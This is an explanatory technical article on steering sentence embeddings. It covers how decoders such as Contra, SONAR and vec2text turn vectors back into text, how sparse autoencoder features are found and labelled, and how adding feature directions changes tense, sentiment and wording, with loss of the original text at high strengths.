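# Steering sentence embeddings: how feature edits change the decoded text, and why strong edits lose the original

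## Sentence embeddings, features and the decoders that turn vectors back into text

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes to represent a sentence or short passage. Search engines and recommendation systems use these vectors because texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Some models, called text decoders, do the reverse and generate text from an embedding. Steering a sentence embedding means changing the vector before decoding it. If a direction in the vector space represents a feature such as "nautical" or "is a question", moving the embedding in that direction should make the decoded text more nautical, or turn it into a question, and leave everything else the same. In practice, other aspects of the text change too, and strong edits tend to change more of them.

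### Comparing vectors and comparing texts

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each one. A sentence encoder pools these token vectors into a single vector, often by averaging them. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, traces today's sentence embeddings to contrastive training of these pooled vectors. Contrastive training teaches the model to place the vectors of matching texts, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, close together and those of unrelated texts far apart.

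The usual yardstick for "near" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on length, so doubling every number in a vector does not change its cosine similarity with other vectors.

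Other measures apply to the texts themselves. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means identical wording. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text, so fluent and predictable prose scores low. In work on steering, classifier accuracy is the share of edited texts that a separately trained classifier assigns to the intended category.

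These measures can give very different results, because a text can have an embedding close to the target and share almost no phrases with the original. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) tests ZSInvert, a method that searches for a text whose embedding matches a given one, on embeddings with added noise. The texts ZSInvert found had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.96 to their targets, but a BLEU score of about 1 out of 100 against the original wording.

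### Where decoders come from

The most direct design is an autoencoder, a model that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a single vector. Linus Lee, whose steering experiments come up throughout this subject, built one called Contra on top of T5, a family of language models with an encoder and a decoder. Lee explains in *Bottleneck T5*, the model's documentation page, that training masked 30% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the decoder had to restore the full text from the vector. The passages came from English Wikipedia, and Contra works best on encyclopaedic prose. It comes in four sizes, with embeddings of 512, 768, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, and accepts up to 512 tokens of text.

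Contra's embeddings always have length 1, and the decoder rescales any vector it receives to length 1, so an edit can change only the vector's direction. The published code draws each token partly at random, so one embedding can decode to different texts on different runs, and some of the difference between an original and an edited text may be due to chance.

SONAR grew out of machine translation. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, started from a translation model for 200 languages, in which the decoder could look at every token of the source sentence. They cut that link and left the decoder with one averaged vector of 1,024 numbers. Their training loss has three parts:

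$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAE}}$$

The translation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MT}}$ penalises wrong tokens in the translated sentence. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ is the squared distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, so minimising it pulls the two embeddings together. The denoising term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAE}}$ trains the model to restore a corrupted sentence in its own language, much as Contra's training does.

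The results for other mixtures explain the odd-looking weights. The table gives the round-trip score (BLEU after encoding a sentence and decoding it into the same language) and the error rate in a search for the correct translation among deliberately similar wrong ones, both averaged over 200 languages.

| Training objective | Round-trip BLEU | Translation search error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6 |
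| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 65.7 |
| Translation and denoising (weight 0.1) | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| SONAR's three-part loss | 32.4 | 15.2 |
| The same, with the decoder trained further | 41.7 | 15.2 |

Plain copying was easy to learn, so a single vector of this size can hold nearly all the wording of a sentence. But the copying model stopped placing translations near each other, so Duquenne and colleagues gave up most of the copying ability to keep a space organised by meaning. That is presumably also where one would hope to find a direction for "nautical". In the last row, further training of the decoder alone gained 9.3 points while the embeddings did not change, so the vectors already held some of the information that had seemed lost.

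*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to more than 4,200 language varieties, again with 1,024 numbers per sentence. The model starts from Llama 3, a general language model. A contrastive loss shapes the space, and the decoder learns from translation without a denoising term. On a standard test of translation into English, the model scores 55.4 on a measure of shared character and word sequences, compared with 52.9 for SONAR. This is indirect evidence about round trips, since the input and output are in different languages. Janeiro and colleagues caution that the quality of decoded text depends on the decoder's training and capacity as well as on the embedding.

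Most embedding models in commercial use come with no decoder. Vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, fits one afterwards. Their purpose was to show a privacy risk: companies store embeddings in outside databases on the assumption that nobody can read them. Given an embedding **e** from an encoder $\phi$, the aim is to find the text $\hat{x}$ whose own embedding comes closest to it:

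$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos(\phi(x), \mathbf{e})$$

Trying every possible text is infeasible, so vec2text uses trained networks to guess a text and then correct it. An inverter network generates a first draft from the target embedding, and the encoder that produced the target then embeds that draft. A corrector network takes the target embedding, the draft's embedding, the difference between them and the draft itself, and writes a new draft. The cycle repeats, up to 50 times in the original experiments. In the strongest setting, the program keeps several candidate texts at each round and continues with those whose embeddings are nearest the target. The method needs to query the encoder but doesn't need access to its internals.

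This loop matters for steering because Vec2text keeps comparing its draft with the vector it was given, whether or not that vector has been edited. Contra and SONAR generate text in a single pass, without this comparison.

### What the round trip loses before any edit

Encoding a text and then decoding its unedited embedding rarely returns the same text. Lee gives three examples for Contra. The sentence about the quick brown fox came back intact. In another, "My name is Linus" became "I'm named after Linus", and "latent spaces of neural network models" became "neural networks of latent space models". The third, a product description, lost the claim that one could "run an entire company" with the software. All the output is fluent, so a reader without the originals would have no reason to suspect a change.

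SONAR tends to paraphrase. In one example from Duquenne and colleagues, a long sentence kept its names and institutions, but "cautioned" became "warned" and "early days" became "early stages". Such substitutions lower the BLEU score even though they barely change the meaning. The average of 41.7 also covers many languages with little training data. English probably scores higher. When Duquenne and colleagues embedded recorded speech and decoded it into text in the same language, English scored 69.7 and Swahili 25.7.

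*Literature review of text autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares all three decoders on one short paragraph containing three model names and the numbers 1024 and 1536. SONAR changed only a couple of words. Contra produced the names "TomatoBox" and "Text4Loaded" and changed the numbers to 1025 and 536. Vec2text, limited to its first draft without corrections, kept both numbers but added a third and garbled the names. The test used only one paragraph, and its technical content puts Contra at a disadvantage.

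Numbers may be a weak point for SONAR as well. In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict SONAR embeddings, which SONAR's decoder then turns into text. On a task that required exact retrieval of numbers from long documents, the model succeeded 21.6% of the time with the decoder fixed and 41% when the decoder could adapt during training. The task tests more than encoding and decoding, so the result suggests where information is lost but doesn't measure how much.

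Vec2text, by Morris and colleagues, has the most impressive headline result, recovering 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from embeddings made by GTR-base, an open retrieval model. Its first drafts had a BLEU score of 31.9 and no exact matches; corrections and a search over candidates raised BLEU to 97.3. Exact recovery was much less common for longer texts. With an OpenAI embedding model, the exact-match rate was 60.9% on texts of about 32 tokens and 8.0% on texts of about 81 tokens, although the cosine similarity to the target was 0.99 in both cases.

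*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the result for GTR-base, with 94% exact recovery. It also found that a vec2text model works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The released model for passages of up to 128 tokens exactly recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts. Morris and colleagues had used a separate model for short texts but never released it.

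In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran a similar test on newer commercial embeddings. They trained vec2text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and again for GTR-base. They then tried it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of texts it recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

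| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These figures are far below 92%, but Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five corrections and did not search over several candidates, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the newer embeddings contain. Much of the meaning seems to survive even where the wording is lost. Every prose category scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares texts by the context-dependent vectors of their tokens.

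Recovery rates on the health-related prompts may overstate how much of the text came from the embedding. Many of these prompts follow stock forms like "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder that has learned common phrasing can fill in without much help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes ran no baseline without the embedding, so their results cannot separate what the vector supplied from what the decoder filled in. Steering results are ambiguous for the same reason, since a decoder that relies heavily on learned phrasing can remove the effect of an edit or add a detail that was in neither the source nor the edit.

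Comparing a steered text with the original sentence measures the loss from encoding and decoding as well as the loss from the edit. A better baseline for the edit's damage is the text decoded from the unedited embedding, or several such texts if the decoder samples at random.

### Thousands of features in a thousand dimensions

A 1,024-dimensional space can hold at most 1,024 directions at right angles to one another, but sentences can differ in far more ways than that. A model can represent more features by letting their directions overlap slightly. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03, positive or negative, so many thousands of nearly perpendicular directions fit. Researchers call this superposition. It works because any one sentence has only a few of the possible features.

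O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that each feature spreads across many dimensions of an embedding and each dimension contributes to many features, so no single number in the embedding means much by itself.

Lee gives two reasons for overlap. Features that almost never occur together, such as cooking and memory allocation in C++, can share a direction because the context makes confusion unlikely. Features that often occur together, such as economics and the US government, can share one because confusing them does little harm. The related pairs look more troublesome for editing, because pushing an embedding towards one feature also moves it towards the other, and the resulting text still reads naturally.

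A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to undo the packing. It rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Lee's version has two steps:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here **x** is the original embedding, and **f** is the list of feature activations, one number per feature, showing how strongly each is present. The matrix $W_e$ and the offset $\mathbf{b}_e$ belong to the SAE's encoder. $W_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ belong to its decoder, which turns activations back into an embedding, not into text. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive activation. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction in the embedding space. The rebuilt embedding $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the offset $\mathbf{b}_d$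 plus each active feature's direction multiplied by its activation.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small, averaged over the training embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the activations, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, so the SAE can lower its loss by using few features. Because this term penalizes all activation, it also causes shrinkage, meaning that the SAE learns activations that are systematically too low. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this with a top-k rule, which keeps the *k* largest activations (from 16 to 128 in their experiments) and sets the rest to zero. They also add an auxiliary loss that reactivates features that have stopped activating on any text.

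No SAE rebuilds embeddings perfectly. The part it misses, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the residual, and no dictionary entry can describe or edit what it contains. A bigger dictionary shrinks the residual only slowly. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts and found that the error falls as a power of the dictionary size, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by about 8 to 12%.

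Lee trained SAEs on Contra embeddings of about 31 million English sentences from MiniPile, a general text collection, in two passes over the data. Lee tried dictionaries 8, 16, 32 and 64 times as large as the embedding, and only the smallest gave good results. It has about 8,000 features for the 1,024-dimensional version of Contra. A large group of these features is unusable because they almost never activate and have no evident meaning. The dictionary is also somewhat mismatched with the decoder, because Contra learned to decode Wikipedia text and the dictionary was trained on a broader mix.

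### How features get their names

Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so Lee used GPT-4 to label them. For each feature, GPT-4 received up to 50 of the sentences that activate it most strongly, along with sentences that do not activate it, and was asked what the first group had in common. The answers include "Nautical terms and situations", "Interrogative sentence structure" and "Written in French language". GPT-4 then estimated what share of each group fits the label, and the difference between the two shares became a confidence score. This gives low scores to uninformative labels like "coherent English sentences", which fit both groups equally well.

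O'Neill and colleagues test feature labels by prediction. One language model writes the label, and another, given only the label and an abstract, predicts whether the feature will activate. The median correlation between the second model's confidence and the feature's actual activation was 0.85 to 0.98 for features learned from astronomy papers, but 0.65 to 0.71 for those from computer science. How well a label describes its feature therefore appears to depend on the field.

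Lee acknowledges that the GPT-4 labels are based only on the strongest activations, so a feature may represent something else at moderate levels, where many edits take place. Both labelling methods also identify only which texts activate a feature. They don't show whether a text decoder will write the kind of text the label names when given an embedding with more of that feature's direction.

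## Adding a feature direction to an embedding

The simplest way to steer an embedding is to add a multiple of a feature direction to it:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here **x** is the original embedding, **d** is the feature direction and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the embedding away from the feature. The text decoder turns **x**′ into text as it would any other embedding.

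Addition uses the same **d** for every sentence. This assumes that the shift has roughly the same meaning wherever it starts, so a shift that makes a recipe nautical would also make a legal notice nautical.

### Where the direction comes from

A sparse autoencoder supplies a direction for each feature in its dictionary, which is that feature's column in the decoder matrix. Lee uses these columns to add features to embeddings. Nobody has to collect examples of a feature beforehand, but the user can choose only features in the dictionary, and a concept may be spread over several columns.

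*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025), a method for editing generated images through their text prompts, combines columns for this reason. It compares the SAE activations of two prompts, such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing", and keeps the features whose activations grow by the largest ratio. It repeats this for many pairs of prompts and extracts the main direction the results share.

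The other common source is a difference of means. Take a set *A* of sentences that have the feature and a set *B* of sentences that lack it, and subtract one average embedding from the other:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\mathbf{x}_a - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{x}_b$$

The sentences don't need to be matched in pairs, because averaging cancels much of the random variation between them. With 100 sentences in each set, the random variation in each average is about a tenth of that in a single sentence. Using more sentences doesn't remove systematic differences between the sets.

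In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) show that an "age" direction also changed the gender of the person in the picture when most of the young people in the example prompts were women and most of the old people were men. To prevent this, they use a language model to write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and then average only the vectors of the words that express it. The second step can't be applied to a sentence embedding, which has already merged all its words into one vector.

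The two kinds of direction are also scaled differently. If **d** is a raw difference of means, α = 1 moves a sentence by the average gap between the two sets. For a column of an SAE decoder, α = 1 has no such meaning, so strengths are comparable only after scaling both directions to the same length.

### One concept, several directions

Different methods can find very different directions for the same concept. Ekin and Gandelsman compared their mean-difference vectors with those from SAEdit for two concepts. The cosine similarity was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime", about the same as for two random directions.

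They conclude from only two concepts, a small sample, that there are several valid ways to steer towards the same concept. The methods did not work equally well, though. Across all the edits they tested on the same image generator, their own method scored 0.38 on a measure of how clearly the edit shows, and SAEdit scored 0.18.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect many directions with the same effect. They study vectors added to a language model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. For small edits, adding α**v** changes the model's output by approximately αJ**v**, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each output to each number in the hidden state. If some vector **v**₀ satisfies J**v**₀ = 0, then **v** and **v** + **v**₀ have the same effect.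 Because **v**₀ can be long, the two can point in quite different directions.

Contra has a simple case of this. Its decoder ignores length, so adding a multiple of an embedding to itself changes nothing.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. They tested five traits in two language models. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The scores may be similar because both vectors steer equally well or because neither changes the text much.

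Although neither comparison used a text decoder for sentence embeddings, they suggest that a feature direction is just one way to produce an effect. Two directions that add the same feature may differ in what else they change.

### How far an edit turns the vector

Suppose that **x** and **d** both have length 1 and are at right angles, as they roughly would be if the sentence had nothing to do with the feature. By Pythagoras, the edited vector has length √(1 + α²). Its cosine similarity to the source is

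$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

and its cosine similarity to the feature direction is α/√(1 + α²).

| Strength α | Length of **x**′ | Cosine to source | Cosine to feature | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 27° |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 63° |
| 4 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 76° |

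For small α, the similarity to the feature grows in proportion to α, while the similarity to the source falls by only about α²/2. Beyond α = 1, the edited vector is closer to the feature direction than to the source sentence. ZSInvert's results show that even a similarity of 0.89 to the source does not guarantee that the wording survives.

The same α does not have the same effect on every sentence. If the cosine between **x** and **d** is already *c*, the edited vector's similarity to the source is

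$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = \frac{1+\alpha c}{\sqrt{1+2\alpha c+\alpha^2}}$$

At α = 1, this gives 0.81 for *c* = 0.3 and 0.59 for *c* = −0.3. The edit therefore turns the embedding further when the sentence conflicts with the feature than when the sentence already has some of it.

One can instead fix the destination and let the strength vary, as Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) do in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. To end at a chosen cosine γ to the feature, a unit vector needs a strength of

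$$\alpha = \gamma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} - c$$

For γ = 0.7, that is 0.64 when *c* = 0.3 and 1.24 when *c* = −0.3.

If an embedding doesn't have length 1, the angle depends on α divided by its length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore defines α as a fraction of the current vector's length, so that a given α has the same meaning across models and layers.

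Addition also makes the vector longer, and some methods scale the result back to its old length:

$$\mathbf{x}'' = \|\mathbf{x}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{x}+\alpha\mathbf{d}\|}$$

The usual reason for rescaling an embedding after an edit is that the next component was trained on vectors of a certain length. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds SAE directions to image embeddings and rescales the edited embeddings so that they remain comparable with unedited ones when a classifier uses them. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) restores the original length after each edit to a language model's hidden states. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) applies the edit just before the speech model's own normalisation step, with the same aim.

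Rescaling does not change the angles in the table, so it cannot recover similarity to the source. It does shrink the part of the vector that came from the source, which plain addition leaves at full length. At α = 2, rescaling cuts that part to 0.45 of its original length.

This may explain a result from Aparin and Gaintseva, who tested seven language models on four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers recognised these concepts almost as well from a hidden state's direction as from the full vector, but did little better than chance when given only its length. Length still affected fluency. At the strongest setting, γ = 0.7, making the vectors 20% longer than the originals gave the lowest perplexity in every run. Longer vectors cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the steering effect. They tried no larger increase, so the best length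 may be greater still. Changing the length can't help with Contra, because its decoder discards length.

### Why similar sentences lie close together

Word embeddings were an early example of this kind of arithmetic. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Sentence embeddings may not work the same way, because an autoencoder can reproduce every sentence perfectly and still arrange the embeddings so that arithmetic on them is useless.

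*Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) proves this for the adversarial autoencoder, which has an encoder *E*, a text decoder *G* and a discriminator. The discriminator is a network trained to distinguish the embeddings of real sentences from random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. The encoder is trained to make the two hard to distinguish, which keeps the embeddings spread out in a regular cloud.

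The proof assumes that the encoder can assign sentences to points in any way at all, and that the discriminator works well enough for the points $z_1,\dots,z_n$ to be treated as fixed draws from the cloud. It also limits how abruptly the decoder's output can change between neighbouring points:

$$|\log p_G(x\mid z_1)-\log p_G(x\mid z_2)| \le L\,\|z_1-z_2\|$$

Under these assumptions, the best achievable reconstruction score,

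$$\max_G\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_G\big(x_i\mid E(x_i)\big),$$

is the same for every one-to-one assignment of sentences to points. The reason is that swapping two sentences only requires the decoder to swap its outputs. Training therefore gives the model no reason to put "the food was good" near "the food was superb", and a small step from either might lead to a sentence about parking.

Denoising is one reason for this. During training, Shen and colleagues delete words at random from a sentence before encoding it, and the decoder has to restore the original. If both of those sentences lose their last word, they become "the food was", and the decoder must give some probability to each original when it decodes that fragment's embedding. Its probabilities can change only gradually across the embedding space, so it scores best when the original sentences have nearby embeddings.

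Shen and colleagues prove this first for four sentences that form two similar pairs. The best score comes from assigning each similar pair to a pair of nearby points. They then take *n* sentences in clusters of size *K*, where damage can turn a sentence into any other in its cluster. The denoising score cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j\ \text{in different clusters}}\log\sigma\big(L\,\|E(x_i)-E(x_j)\|\big)-\log K$$

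where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Each term in the sum is negative and approaches zero as the two points move apart, so this ceiling is higher when different clusters occupy separate regions.

Shen and colleagues generated 500 strings of 50 zeros and ones in five clusters, then trained a plain autoencoder and a denoising autoencoder to represent them in two dimensions. Both reproduced the strings perfectly, but only the denoising autoencoder kept the clusters apart.

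On Yelp restaurant reviews, the denoising model preserved 1.5 to 2 times as many of each sentence's nearest neighbours, judged by wording, as the plain model did. The plain model still preserved some, so ordinary training evidently produces some order that the theorem does not require. SONAR's training results fit this pattern, since plain copying scattered the translations far more than denoising did.

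However, the theorems concern neighbourhoods, and adding a feature direction relies on the same step working throughout the space. Similar sentences could lie close together even if the step from present to past tense pointed in a different direction in each part of the space. Experiments are needed to test this.

Narasimhan, Dey and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, argue that deleting words during training can bring sentences with opposite meanings closer together. For example, "the food was good" and "the food was bad" become identical when the last word is deleted, so training pulls their embeddings together. In their artificial dataset of 1,950 sentences, where "spicy" counts as a complaint, the denoising model's nearest neighbour to "the man said the pasta is spicy" was "the man said the pasta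 is good".

Their alternative adds a limited amount of noise to the word vectors, which makes words with similar vectors hard to tell apart during training. Combining this noise with word deletion changed the sentiment of Yelp reviews about as often as deletion alone (80.8% against 81.2%) and preserved slightly more of the wording. Out of 200 sentences, human judges preferred a version of the new method with less word deletion on 47 and the old method on 34, but rated both as bad on 75.

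The neighbourhood explanation is less certain than the improvement. On a dataset of verb tenses, the nearest sentence in a different tense ranked about fifth among a sentence's neighbours in the new model and about ninth in the old one, although it was farther away in the new model. By rank, the new model separated the tenses less well, yet its edits changed tense just as reliably and preserved more of the text.

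### Changing tense and sentiment

Shen and colleagues tested addition on the Yelp reviews with mean-difference directions. They averaged the embeddings of 100 past-tense sentences and of 100 present-tense sentences, and used the difference between the averages as a "tense vector" **v**. They then added or subtracted **v** to switch the tense of new sentences. The models were trained without tense labels. The table gives the share of outputs with the intended tense, their BLEU score against the input, and their perplexity.

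| Model | Tense accuracy (%) | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial autoencoder | 9.7 | 82.2 | 37.4 |
| Variational autoencoder | 49.0 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| Denoising adversarial autoencoder | 50.3 | 54.3 | 32.0 |

The plain model's BLEU score is high mostly because the model fails to change anything. The variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the embedding itself, changed the tense about as often as the denoising model but lost more of the text. On 200 test sentences, human judges preferred the denoising model's output 48 times and the variational model's 25 times. After excluding 34 sentences, they found that the denoising model had changed the tense successfully in 44.6% of the rest.

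In one good case, the denoising model changed "enjoy" to "enjoyed" in "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge" and kept the rest of the sentence. In another sentence, the writer says they would not have waited "had they informed me of the charge". The model changed that clause to "they have informed me of the charge". Shen and colleagues count this as a proper change of grammatical mood, but it reverses what happened.

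For sentiment, they built the vector in the same way from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and tried three strengths.

| Model and edit | Sentiment accuracy (%) | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ±**v** | 7.2 | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Plain, ±1.5**v** | 25.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Plain, ±2**v** | 57.5 | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| Denoising, ±**v** | 36.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| Denoising, ±1.5**v** | 73.6 | 18.2 | 54.1 |
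| Denoising, ±2**v** | 91.8 | 7.3 | 61.8 |

Shifting embeddings by the full average difference between positive and negative reviews changed the sentiment of only 36.2% of sentences, even in the better model, the denoising one. Doubling the shift raised that to 91.8%, but little of the original wording remained. An older system trained on sentiment labels changed the sentiment of 81.7% of sentences with a BLEU score of 12.4, close to what the denoising model would achieve between its two stronger settings. The older system's output was more fluent, with a perplexity of 38.4.

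The table also suggests that denoising improves fluency but barely changes the trade-off between accuracy and wording. At ±2**v**, the plain model had an accuracy of 57.5%, a BLEU score of 27.4 and a perplexity of 139.8. A straight line between the denoising model's two weaker settings gives an accuracy of about 58% and a perplexity of about 48 at the same BLEU score.

For example, the denoising model was given the complaint "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy". Adding **v** to its embedding gave "the food is tremendous and fresh", adding 1.5**v** gave "the food is sensational and fresh", and adding 2**v** gave "the food is gigantic". The last output is fluent and still about food, but it is no longer clearly praise and has lost the second adjective. The plain model returned the complaint unchanged at **v** and 1.5**v**, and produced "the food is entirely and beef" at 2**v**.

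In the other direction, the weakest edit to a favourable review produced "i really love the authentic food and will never come back again", where only the second half is negative. At −1.5**v** the writer disliked the food as well, and at −2**v** the text no longer mentioned the food and the complaint was about "pretentious service".

### Steering vectors without an encoder

The autoencoders in these experiments learned their embeddings to reconstruct text. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) asked whether an ordinary language model could also reconstruct text without further training. They used the smallest version of GPT-2 and kept all its weights fixed.

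For each sentence, they started from a random vector **z**, added it to the model's hidden states, and adjusted it by gradient descent to make that sentence as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = \arg\max_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},\mathbf{z})$$

Given only this vector and a start marker, GPT-2 regenerated the sentences almost perfectly. The BLEU score was over 99 when Subramani and colleagues added the vector in the middle layers, at the first token alone. It was 34.0 when they added the vector at the input layer and 6.7 when they added it just before the output. Eight random starting points gave eight different vectors for each sentence, and in 63 of 64 cases all eight regenerated it. These vectors were close together, and their average also regenerated the sentences, with a BLEU score of 99.4.

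To change sentiment, Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews, then added the difference between the two groups' mean vectors, multiplied by λ, to the vector of a new sentence. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at λ = 0.5 or 1, and became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5 and 2. The text changes in jumps even though the vector moves smoothly as λ increases. "The taste is excellent!" also stayed the same up to λ = 1, then became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter" at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

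Overall, the method performed about as well as the autoencoders of Shen and colleagues, and it remained competitive with only ten example sentences per class. Sentence arithmetic therefore probably does not depend on a denoising objective in particular. GPT-2's ordinary training on text seems to have produced enough structure for it to work. However, the method has no encoder, so it needs a separate optimisation to find the vector for each new sentence before anyone can edit it.

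### Adding several features at once

Addition extends directly to several features:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha_1\mathbf{d}_1 + \alpha_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + \alpha_k\mathbf{d}_k$$

Suppose *k* feature directions, each of length 1, are at right angles to one another and to a unit embedding. Adding them all at strength α gives an embedding whose cosine to the source is 1/√(1 + *k*α²). At α = 1, this cosine is 0.71 with one feature and 0.5 with three. Each feature's cosine to the result also falls from 0.71 to 0.5, so each feature is weaker relative to the whole. Raising the strengths to compensate moves the embedding further from the source.

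The order of the additions matters only if the vector is rescaled between them. Suppose an editor adds three such features at α = 1 and rescales the vector to length 1 after each step. In the result, the last feature has a weight of 0.71, the second has 0.5, and the first feature and the source each have 0.35. If the editor instead rescales once, after adding all three, each feature and the source have a weight of 0.5.

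Lee combined three features, "Historical analysis and commentary", "Sweet Treats and Baking" and "Nautical terms and situations", in a passage about research into knowledge representation and software for clearer thinking. The result describes research into "the sea and shipwrecks of the Atlantic Ocean" that led to "modern food and cake decorations" and to a finer "craft of sailing and vanilla". The sentence is grammatical and all three features are easy to recognise, but little remains of the source except the idea that research helped to develop something. Lee selected this example by hand, so it shows that features can combine this clearly but not how often they do.

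### Learning the edit from pairs of sentences

Adding a fixed direction changes every embedding in the same way, but some edits need different changes in different sentences. Simplifying a text, for instance, may mean replacing a rare word in one sentence and dropping a clause in another.

In *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings*, Shardlow (2025) trained a small network *g* to predict the SONAR embedding of a simple sentence from the embedding of its complex counterpart. SONAR's unchanged decoder then turned the prediction into text. Shardlow trained *g* on about 488,000 sentence pairs, nearly all from English Wikipedia and its simplified edition, to minimise the squared distance between predicted and actual embeddings.

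This is a generalisation of the mean difference. Given pairs of complex and simple embeddings $(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_i)$, the fixed shift that minimises the same error,

$$\min_{\mathbf{d}}\ \sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{y}_i\|^2,$$

is the average of the $\mathbf{y}_i$ minus the average of the $\mathbf{x}_i$. A mean-difference direction is thus the best possible edit for someone who must treat every sentence alike, and the network removes that restriction.

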